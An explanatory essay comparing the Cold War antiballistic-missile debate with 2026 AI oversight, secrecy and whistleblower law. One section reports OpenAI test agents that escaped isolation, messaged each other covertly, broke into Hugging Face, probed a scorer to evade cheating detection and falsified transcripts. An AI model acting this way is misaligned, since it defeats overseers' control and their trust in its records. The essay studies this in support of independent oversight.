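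In 1968 the Defense Department let Bethe and Garwin use formerly secret material in the same magazine, even though they were attacking its project. It could do so because the reviewers' job was to protect secret facts, and Bethe's conclusions weren't secret.

The Argonne physicists had nothing to submit, because they worked from published material. This also meant that a reporter could check what they said.

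Secrecy still gave officials an advantage, because they could choose what to release. In November 1966 Robert McNamara revealed that the Soviet Union was deploying missile defenses. Defense Department leaks then described a second, larger system along the routes American missiles would fly. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, part of the book on science advisers, it later became clear that the second system was meant to shoot down aircraft. A critic without access to the intelligence could not have shown that in 1967, when the pressure on President Johnson was greatest.

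### The president's advisers

Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) also owed the president confidentiality about their opinions as well as secret facts. In 1969 almost all of them thought deploying Safeguard was senseless, and the administration asked them to keep this to themselves. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to testify for a limited deployment.

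Garwin found a way to work within this rule. He led a confidential review of the supersonic airliner for Nixon, then testified against the airliner as a private citizen without revealing what the review had said. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to a congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was "highly critical," and added that the White House would not release it. The report was highly critical, but under this arrangement Garwin couldn't quote it to correct DuBridge. Environmentalists had to sue to get it.

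Other advisers left without a public quarrel. Bridger describes how George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, helped design an electronic barrier for Vietnam in the hope of winding down the war. When the military used the work to escalate it instead, he resigned. He later testified against the missile system, which he could discuss using public information.

### What speaking cost the missile critics

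Several Argonne scientists each spent hundreds of dollars on the campaign, equivalent to several thousand today. That was a substantial but affordable sacrifice on a government laboratory salary.

Government advisers who spoke out had some reason to fear being punished individually. In 1954 the government had revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, partly because he opposed the hydrogen bomb. But the best-documented reprisal over antiballistic missiles and the supersonic airliner was Nixon's decision to dismantle the science advisory system, which punished advisers as a group. Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger publicly contradicted the Pentagon's research director in 1970 and remained professors at Stanford and Princeton.

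### What only the companies can see

Anyone can question a released AI model and publish the answers. Outsiders can't do this with the unreleased models that worried the employees who spoke to Axios in November, and they can't read the companies' internal test results or incident logs unless the companies share them.

The companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A competitor could copy a model's design, and a thief who obtained the model could run it without safeguards. A detailed account of how agents broke into a system could help other attackers.

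But company secrecy has fewer limits than classification. Since 1972, presidential orders have forbidden officials to classify information merely to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Officials have broken that rule, but critics can appeal to it. A typical confidentiality agreement covers whatever the company hasn't made public, embarrassing or not. Members of Congress can also get classified briefings as part of their work, and Senator Jackson got one for Edward Stern in Seattle. To see an AI company's files, they need its cooperation or a subpoena.

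An AI employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement usually risks dismissal and a lawsuit, which are lighter penalties than the prison sentence that can follow from disclosing weapons secrets. Those risks may still be enough to silence someone paid largely in shares.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym and with some safeguards switched off. It ran the models as agents, which work through a task on their own, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, left each other messages in a shared software store, and eventually reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where researchers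 share AI models and data.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. So even if OpenAI had wanted to keep the incident quiet, another company had records of it and investigators were already involved.

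The agents also broke into a cluster of computers inside OpenAI and exposed some of the company's internal data to the internet. No outside victim had records of this break-in, and almost everything the public knows about it comes from OpenAI.

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report with an unflattering timeline. Around May 26 an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The agents got out again the next day, and OpenAI didn't notice until July 19.

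That was 54 days after the team's first observation. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It also wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

Outsiders can count those 54 days on a calendar, much as the Argonne physicists worked out distances from Spartan's published range. But outsiders can't check whether the company's timeline is complete.

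### What METR and Redwood could check

Three researchers did get inside: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They describe the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could study, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. The events in May, the break-in at OpenAI itself, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in total.

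Within those limits, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face, which could see what the agents did to its servers but couldn't read their reasoning, had concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found from the records that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would catch them cheating.

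The second and third visits mattered too. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026), Cotra says the team learned how the agents organized themselves only on its last day there. If OpenAI had allowed only the original two days, the team would have published a less accurate account, probably without knowing it.

The three investigators couldn't read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI. The model they used most, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The investigators did not notice it lying but were "not confident we would have detected it," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

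The logs had a similar problem. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. The investigators found only small-scale falsification, and the agents had done it to fool a scorer, not METR. But future investigators may have to check that the evidence is genuine before drawing conclusions from it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from the general terms of the work. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. That is reassuring, but readers cannot check it themselves.

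The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage others from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions. Bethe, by contrast, didn't have to worry that he would lose access to the next missile if he wrote a harsh article.

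The Indian Express also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, as saying that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts." He thought the break-in at OpenAI itself was more useful for judging how serious the problem was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent. Both claims can be true, since no AI company had previously given outsiders this much material about such an incident.

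### Contracts, shares and dismissal

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said the shares at stake were about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, Sam Altman apologized, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares, and it released former employees from the promise.

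Former employees can now criticize OpenAI more freely, but they still can't reveal confidential information. Bethe could publish because of a similar line between facts and conclusions. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he could say that the industry was behaving irresponsibly because that was his opinion. He would have taken a much larger risk by publishing the test results that supported it.

Sharing documents with outside colleagues is especially risky for current employees. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for leaking. He later said he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI disputed his account of why it fired him.

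A similar case followed in 2026, involving people who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. On October 1, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organization. According to the *Journal*'s later account, which appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), OpenAI was looking for the source of a suspected leak about the internal designs of its models. That leak was not about the rogue agents, though the two matters overlapped.

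The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He and Balesni had been trying to get the companies to agree not to build models that do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. On September 1 the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used roughly that kind of technique. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused" but said he too was worried about a race toward models nobody could monitor.

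That month OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, was the leaker, and wanted to see the researchers' messages to him. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The company's statement of October 9, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), called this a "breach of trust" but gave no further details. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

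All three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denied leaking to reporters. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), the researchers said the article had hurt their work on an agreement between companies. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from it. Korbak said he was told that his offense was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once had permission for this access, had asked the company to end it, and had reported opening a sensitive message by accident. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for firing her unclear.

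Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. A company may reasonably investigate a leak of its most valuable designs. The deleted messages might have supported the researchers' denials, and without them the researchers are harder to clear. But the researchers said OpenAI had never told them in writing what information they were supposed to have mishandled, and a policy isn't clear if employees first learn of it when they are fired.

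Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He had an interest in saying so, but the claim is easy to believe, because the man responsible for helping outsiders examine the company's worst known incident had lost his job, partly, by his account, over how he spoke to them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing exactly what its employees may tell an outside investigator, as the three have asked.

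### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower protection is law or policy that shields an employee from punishment for reporting danger or wrongdoing. The rules for AI mostly protect people who report to the government and do little for someone who goes to a newspaper or another researcher.

California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These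 protections don't cover contractors or most other staff, so an engineer who happened to notice a dangerous test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people, including former employees and contractors. It would protect reports to federal regulators, Congress or superiors about violations of law and about serious dangers that a company had failed to address. A worker who lost their job for making such a report could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company couldn't make workers sign these rights away. The bill has sponsors from both parties but has not become law.

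A proposal in New York City would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports, making up for some of the money they stand to lose. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But whistleblowers get these rewards only if the company has broken a rule that carries a fine, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

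The European Union's whistleblower directive gives people more choice about whom to tell. It can protect someone who goes to the press if official channels fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. It covers employees, contractors and shareholders, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. However, it applies only to breaches of EU law, not to danger in general, and it does little for an employee in San Francisco with an American contract.

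Older American laws fill some of the gaps. A 2016 law protects people from liability when they confidentially disclose trade secrets to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. And now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on its shareholders. For example, it would protect an employee who told the SEC that the company had lied to investors about its safety measures. OpenAI's employees will get the same protection if it goes public as planned.

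The three researchers at OpenAI probably had jobs that SB 53 covers. If they had told California's attorney general that unreadable models posed a catastrophic danger, the law might well have protected them. It doesn't protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, even though METR could understand the technical problem much better than most prosecutors. A state could close this gap by also protecting disclosures to approved outside evaluators and requiring those evaluators to keep legitimate trade secrets confidential.

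### Who could take the independent physicist's place?

The Argonne physicists understood the technology, were paid by an agency that wasn't building the missiles, and had enough public information to check the Army's claims. No group in AI has all three advantages.

Embedded evaluators come closest to having an insider's access. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff the "employee-like access" that Amodei had promised. It told employees to share information with them, except in a few categories, such as model architectures (the basic designs of its models), that it thought were too likely to leak. The exception is understandable, but it covers the subject that Korbak and Balesni thought most urgent. Evaluators can partly get around it by measuring how much of a model's reasoning they can read, whatever its design. They would find it harder to warn about a design the company was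 planning but hadn't yet built.

OpenAI has been more cautious. It ran a pilot with METR and Redwood, and METR said that OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share. On November 13, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) described a narrower arrangement, in which Transluce, a nonprofit research group, would work at OpenAI for six weeks and judge whether the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

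Three days later OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but noted that the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the program as part of its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz worried that it was backing away from Altman's stronger pledge. A short pilot could lead to a permanent program, but a company can also let it expire quietly.

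Both companies can choose their assessors and decline to rehire them. METR's footnote about its working relationships shows why that matters even when nobody makes a threat. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that inspectors get access to nuclear systems and airplanes, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. Those inspectors have legal authority. An evaluator would be far more independent if a regulator made the choice and the company only paid a fee.

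Government institutes could fill this role. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ people who can test advanced models and don't need the companies' money. They resemble Argonne in this. But their access to unreleased models mostly depends on the companies' consent, and their staff can't campaign as freely as physicists on vacation could. An administration that wants AI to advance quickly can also ignore its own experts or shut their office, as Nixon did with PSAC.

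University researchers without special access are the most independent. They can experiment on models that anyone can download, check the reasoning behind a company's safety claims, and read its reports as closely as the Argonne group read the Army's testimony. But they can't tell whether an unreleased model behaves like the ones they study.

Companies could make these academics much more useful by releasing more of the raw evidence after an incident. OpenAI, for example, could have its own staff and METR remove the secrets from a large sample of the Hugging Face transcripts, then publish the sample. Any university group could then check whether the agents were really targeting the scorer, which is hard to do from thirty excerpts.

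## How did experts who disagreed affect the debate?

Experts who supported missile defense gave the Nixon administration serious arguments in 1969. Most were about whether American missiles were in danger, while critics mainly asked whether the proposed Safeguard system could protect them. A professional society tried to settle the dispute by judging the experts' conduct, but its verdict was also disputed. AI researchers also disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control. Doubt hurt the missile program because Congress had to vote for it, but it mostly helps AI companies because Congress would have to vote to restrain them.

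### The case for building a defense

The Soviet Union was adding large missiles quickly. It displayed a new one, the SS-9, in 1967, and American intelligence estimated that it could carry a 25-megaton warhead. *Preponderance Lost*, a chapter from a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, reports that the Soviets later tested it with several warheads, and that the test pattern seemed to American analysts to match the layout of Minuteman silos. In May 1969, John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said the Soviets could have 500 SS-9s by 1975, each with three warheads, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). He thought fewer than 100 of more than 1,000 American missiles might survive an attack by that force.

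Supporters also had a good answer to the arms-race objection, because a defense of missile silos would only protect America's own ability to retaliate.

American planners also worried about China. They thought its leaders were irrational and might not back down in a crisis the way the Soviets had over Cuba in 1962. Leon Johnson, a retired Air Force general, argued in Time that a missile defense would let a president fight a limited conventional war against a country with a few primitive missiles, instead of having to choose between giving in to blackmail and destroying the country.

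Supporters expected engineers to improve the system after the Army had built it. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), by a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon, concluded that the United States could deploy a system quickly and then upgrade it fast enough to stay effective against China, and possibly the Soviet Union. Eminent scientists had underestimated missiles before. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told senators that he didn't expect accurate intercontinental missiles for many years.

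The critics had a better record on missile defense than Bush had on missiles. They had opposed two earlier designs, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) notes that the Pentagon later conceded that the money for Nike-Zeus would have been wasted, and that Nike-X, if ordered in 1963, would have been obsolete by 1966, two years before the Army could have finished it. The federation was campaigning against Safeguard, but it cited the Pentagon's own testimony. Safeguard was also harder to upgrade than the task force's argument suggested, because its most vulnerable parts were its large, expensive radars.

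### The Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy

In 1969 Nitze and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, founded the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy to lobby Congress for the system. Its most active expert was Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned nuclear strategist who taught at the University of Chicago. According to Powerbase's wiki entry *Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy*, he recruited graduate students to work in the committee's office, including Paul Wolfowitz and Richard Perle, who both later held senior Pentagon posts. They drafted material for Senator Henry Jackson.

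The Army had also been looking for scientists to support Sentinel. Stanley Resor, the secretary of the Army, wrote to the secretary of defense that nongovernment scientists should answer the critics, and that the Army would give "all possible assistance" to those who wrote articles in favor of the system. *The Washington Post* attacked the plan in a February 1969 editorial called "The Big ABM Brainwash."

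In 1959, Wohlstetter argued in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" that American nuclear forces were more vulnerable to a surprise attack than most people assumed. He made much the same argument about Minuteman missiles ten years later.

### How many Minutemen would survive?

Wohlstetter and the Defense Department estimated that about 50 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles (5%) would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens of MIT, a former Pentagon weapons analyst who opposed Safeguard, estimated that at least 250 (25%) would survive.

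Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, pointed out that either calculation required only high school mathematics. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had advised the government on arms control, plainly sympathized with the ABM's opponents, but the arithmetic supports him. The two men got different answers because they made different assumptions about Soviet accuracy, warhead size, silo strength and Soviet tactics.

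A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the assumptions mattered. The administration projected 420 SS-9s with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads. Wohlstetter assumed that a working warhead would destroy its silo 95% of the time. If one missile in five failed, and the Soviets could replace every failure at once with a warhead from another missile, about 1,000 working warheads would arrive, one for each silo, and about 50 Minutemen would survive.

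If the Soviets couldn't replace the failures, they could aim two warheads at each of 260 silos and one at each of the other 740. About 190 Minutemen would survive, or 19%. If each working warhead also had an 85% chance of destroying its silo instead of 95%, about 260 would survive, or 26%. Changing these two assumptions is enough to get from Wohlstetter's answer to Rathjens's, although Rathjens reached his differently.

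Strategists called the replacement of failed missiles "reprogramming." Richard Garwin, the IBM physicist, said it was possible in principle but would require the Soviets to choose new flight paths for reserve missiles within seconds. The Pentagon had rejected a similar proposal for Minuteman. Garwin wrote that if he were planning the attack, he would instead aim two warheads at every silo. That would take 2,000 warheads, or about 667 SS-9s. The administration thought the Soviets might build 50 a year, so the extra missiles needed without reprogramming would have taken them about five more years. Whether the danger was near enough to justify starting Safeguard in 1969 therefore depended largely on whether the Soviets could reprogram.

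Rathjens thought the dispute over percentages missed the point. He told senators that Minuteman would become vulnerable sometime in the 1970s, whether in 1974 or 1978, and that Safeguard would then add "very, very little" to its chances of survival. Doty explained that enough Minutemen would survive an attack by far fewer than 500 SS-9s without a defense, while many more than 500 would overwhelm Safeguard. The system would make a real difference only if the Soviets built a force of roughly the size its supporters had assumed and then stopped.

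The Pentagon moved toward this view. In 1970 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the threat could turn out "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle." He also said that smaller radars would be cheaper if the defense had to grow.

The threat also developed more slowly than Foster had projected. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) argued from the administration's own figures that the danger was receding or vanishing. The Soviet Union first tested warheads that could steer to separate targets in 1973 and then deployed many of them. The supporters had correctly predicted the direction of the Soviet program, but not its timing.

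### The Operations Research Society's verdict

Operations research uses mathematics to improve how organizations and weapons work. It grew out of the Second World War, when analysts could test their ideas against records of actual battles. In November 1969, three months after the Senate vote on Safeguard, Wohlstetter, a member of the Operations Research Society of America, asked the society to examine the professional conduct of his opponents, who were not members.

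The society's council agreed three days later and appointed six people to do it. The opponents refused to take part. In May 1971 the council voted eight to five to publish the result, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and two of the eight had helped write it.

The committee called the opponents' analyses "often inappropriate, misleading, or factually in error." It criticized six people, including Rathjens, Jerome Wiesner, the MIT physicist Steven Weinberg and Wolfgang Panofsky. *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (Congressional Record, 1971) reprints a column by Joseph Alsop, who supported the verdict. Alsop reported that the committee accused Rathjens of omitting data that weakened his case, and Wiesner and Weinberg of presenting calculations as official when they weren't. The committee praised Wohlstetter's calculations.

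Some of the criticism was fair. Rathjens admitted he had been wrong to say that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviets could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had assumed that they could not replace 15% of the failures. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate, thought Rathjens had at first exaggerated how safe Minuteman was. But Rathjens had publicly retreated from that claim two months before the Senate voted, which the committee didn't mention.

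In a 26-page reply, Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of, according to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation* (1971). They and others objected mainly that the committee had examined whether Minuteman was in danger, as Wohlstetter had asked, but had barely considered whether Safeguard would help. Doty compared this to judging a debate after removing most of the ground one side stood on.

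Doty also showed that the committee had applied different standards to the two sides. It accepted Wohlstetter's assumption about reprogramming because he had not claimed that either country could do it yet, and it spent nine pages suggesting how they might do it. Panofsky had questioned a different tactic, in which submarines would explode warheads above the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos while other warheads destroyed American bombers. The committee said that anyone who doubted this tactic must show that no reasonable version of the attack would succeed.

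Nobody had given the accused any rules in advance, and Panofsky learned of the investigation only when he received the finished report. One committee member, Howard Berger, had been a Pentagon official during the debate. The Federation of American Scientists added that Rathjens had once removed Berger from a position, and that Berger left that employer soon afterward. Alsop reported that Berger disputed the charge that he held a personal grudge.

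The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, defended the report in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters. He thought statisticians could properly criticize statistics by nonstatisticians, and that the committee had to limit its work. The editor noted that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as one of his specialties in a directory of scientists. Edie was right that membership shouldn't protect anyone from criticism. But the society's name made the report look like a verdict. If the six committee members had published their criticisms under their own names, readers would have weighed them as individual opinions.

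Garwin pointed out that the committee spent 63 pages on how participants had behaved but ignored Foster's misleading account of when he had consulted the president's science advisers.

The report changed few minds. Of the people Doty knew who understood the subject well, every opponent of missile defense disliked the report and every supporter but one approved. Donald Rumsfeld, then a White House counselor, congratulated the society's president, Robert Machol, and predicted that experts would now be "considerably more careful" before Congress. Philip Morse, the society's first president, threatened to leave it, complaining that the report left no room for honest disagreement about assumptions.

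### Did the experts change their theories to fit their side?

In *The Politics of ABM* (1969), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accused both sides of adopting strategic doctrines they had previously doubted. He observed that supporters of missile defense had once believed firmly in deterrence and were now challenging it, while opponents, many of them on the left, had distrusted deterrence and were now its strongest defenders. Some opponents would consider launching American missiles as soon as radar warned of an attack, which supporters thought was reckless.

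Garwin's letter partly supports his view. Garwin defended this "launch on warning" as a way to make Minuteman safe without Safeguard. He meant confirmed warning, possibly including nuclear explosions. Even so, critics of an arms race were now recommending that a president decide within minutes whether to fire, and a false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

Wildavsky's account fits the scientists who had advised presidents less well, because they had been arguing since the early 1960s that a city defense would endanger deterrence. It doesn't fit Nitze either, because he had always believed that American superiority, rather than a balance, kept the peace. His charge is probably fairest to the politicians and activists who joined the argument in 1969 and needed a theory quickly.

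### Researchers who think the danger of AI is remote

Most AI researchers think extinction from AI is possible but unlikely. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%, but more than a third put it at 10% or higher. The survey predates the models and incidents of 2026.

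Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known skeptic. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence and that engineers will build safeguards into the systems that do. In 2023 he compared worrying about the safety of such systems to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

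LeCun's turbojet argument resembles the case for building Sentinel and improving it later. That reasoning works when engineers can learn from failures, as they did with jet engines, but people who fear loss of control think one failure could be too large to recover from. LeCun has a stake in the technical dispute, since he left Meta and founded a company that pursues a different approach.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology." They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new methods slowly and don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true chance is above zero. They also worry that strict limits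 on who may build AI would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakens part of this argument. OpenAI's agents got out during an internal test, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. But Hugging Face detected the break-in within days, and a company with better monitoring might have prevented it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably call the attack a serious but familiar kind of security failure.

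Experts can doubt the technology and still support rules for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, thinks their makers exaggerate how close they are to human-level AI. But he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and told a Senate subcommittee that year that the government should regulate the industry because unreliable systems can do great harm.

Money has amplified the disagreement. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards. Acheson and Nitze's committee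 was tiny by comparison, and its main strength was Wohlstetter's knowledge of the subject.

### Do warnings speed up the race?

Some critics of AI safety campaigners say that warnings encourage people to build the systems they describe, by convincing them how powerful those systems could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had warned about superintelligence for two decades when Sam Altman supplied good evidence for this view in February 2023. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate the development of superintelligence. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the field, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

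*Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people concerned about AI, describes how Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to pursue an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Germany decided against a full program in 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts feared the Soviets would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961, American intelligence concluded that they had four, but the United States had already rushed to build its own.

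In both the antiballistic missile and AI debates, experts warned that a rival was about to get ahead. Hans Bethe's warning about Sentinel gave nobody a reason to build an antiballistic missile system faster. Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to classify, because a government could conclude from it only that AI might soon be immensely powerful and decide to develop it faster.

Warnings probably affected the race more when few people took the technology seriously. Yudkowsky was persuading people who might otherwise have worked on something else. By 2026 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Coxon could tell their investors little about AI's potential that they didn't already believe.

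### Whom does doubt help?

Doty divided the argument over Safeguard into three questions: whether Minuteman needed protection, whether Safeguard could provide it, and whether the political benefits were worth the price. Supporters had to persuade senators on enough of these questions to win a vote. A senator who accepted Wohlstetter's 5% estimate could still vote no because he agreed with the critics about the radars.

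Doubts about the antiballistic missile program nearly stopped it in 1969. The next year, the doubters won over John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who usually supported the Pentagon. He led the effort to remove the planned defense against China from the bill.

Sponsors of a law restraining AI companies must likewise persuade legislators that the danger is real, that the law would reduce it, and that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. A senator can vote no because he agrees with LeCun about the danger, or because he fears that China will ignore the rules. To block the law, the companies need only show that experts disagree, even if they can't show that LeCun is right.

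The Operations Research Society's committee expected Panofsky to prove that no version of an attack would work. AI researchers are in practice in the same position, because they have to show that loss of control will happen, though nobody has shown that it won't. If companies needed a license to train each new model, the same uncertainty would count against the companies.

A senator who can't decide between experts' forecasts could still vote for measures that both sides support. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues, who expect AI to change the world much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Both groups agreed that nobody knows how to ensure that advanced AI does what people intend, that AI shouldn't control critical systems yet, that transparency and outside audits would help, and that governments should watch for a company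 secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly.

### Could anyone judge the AI experts?

No organization has the authority to judge how researchers behave in the public argument about AI. A professional society could try, but many of its members would work for the companies whose critics it was judging. *Science* made a similar point about the Operations Research Society in 1971, noting that many of its members had past or present ties to the military.

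Doty thought professional societies should leave disputes about doctrine alone and investigate only obvious and serious misconduct, as universities do. By that standard, a society could reasonably investigate a researcher who invented test results or hid a payment, but not Coxon for thinking that loss of control is more likely than not, or LeCun for calling the idea nonsense.

Checking claims while legislators can still use the answers would be more useful. Doty suggested that congressional committees hire small, balanced panels of respected scientists who would agree to stay out of the public debate. These scientists would help choose witnesses, question them, demand written answers and summarize what remained in dispute. He also wanted experts to defend their papers before the rest of a panel, because people tend to revise a weak argument when their peers are about to examine it.

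The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, does some of this work. Its reviews of the evidence, to which more than 100 experts contribute, record where researchers disagree but don't judge individuals. However, it can't question a witness from OpenAI or require an answer. A congressional panel of the kind Doty described could ask Kokotajlo how he arrived at his estimate of a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. It could also ask the companies for the measurements that would raise or lower that estimate, and publish the assumptions the two sides disagree on.
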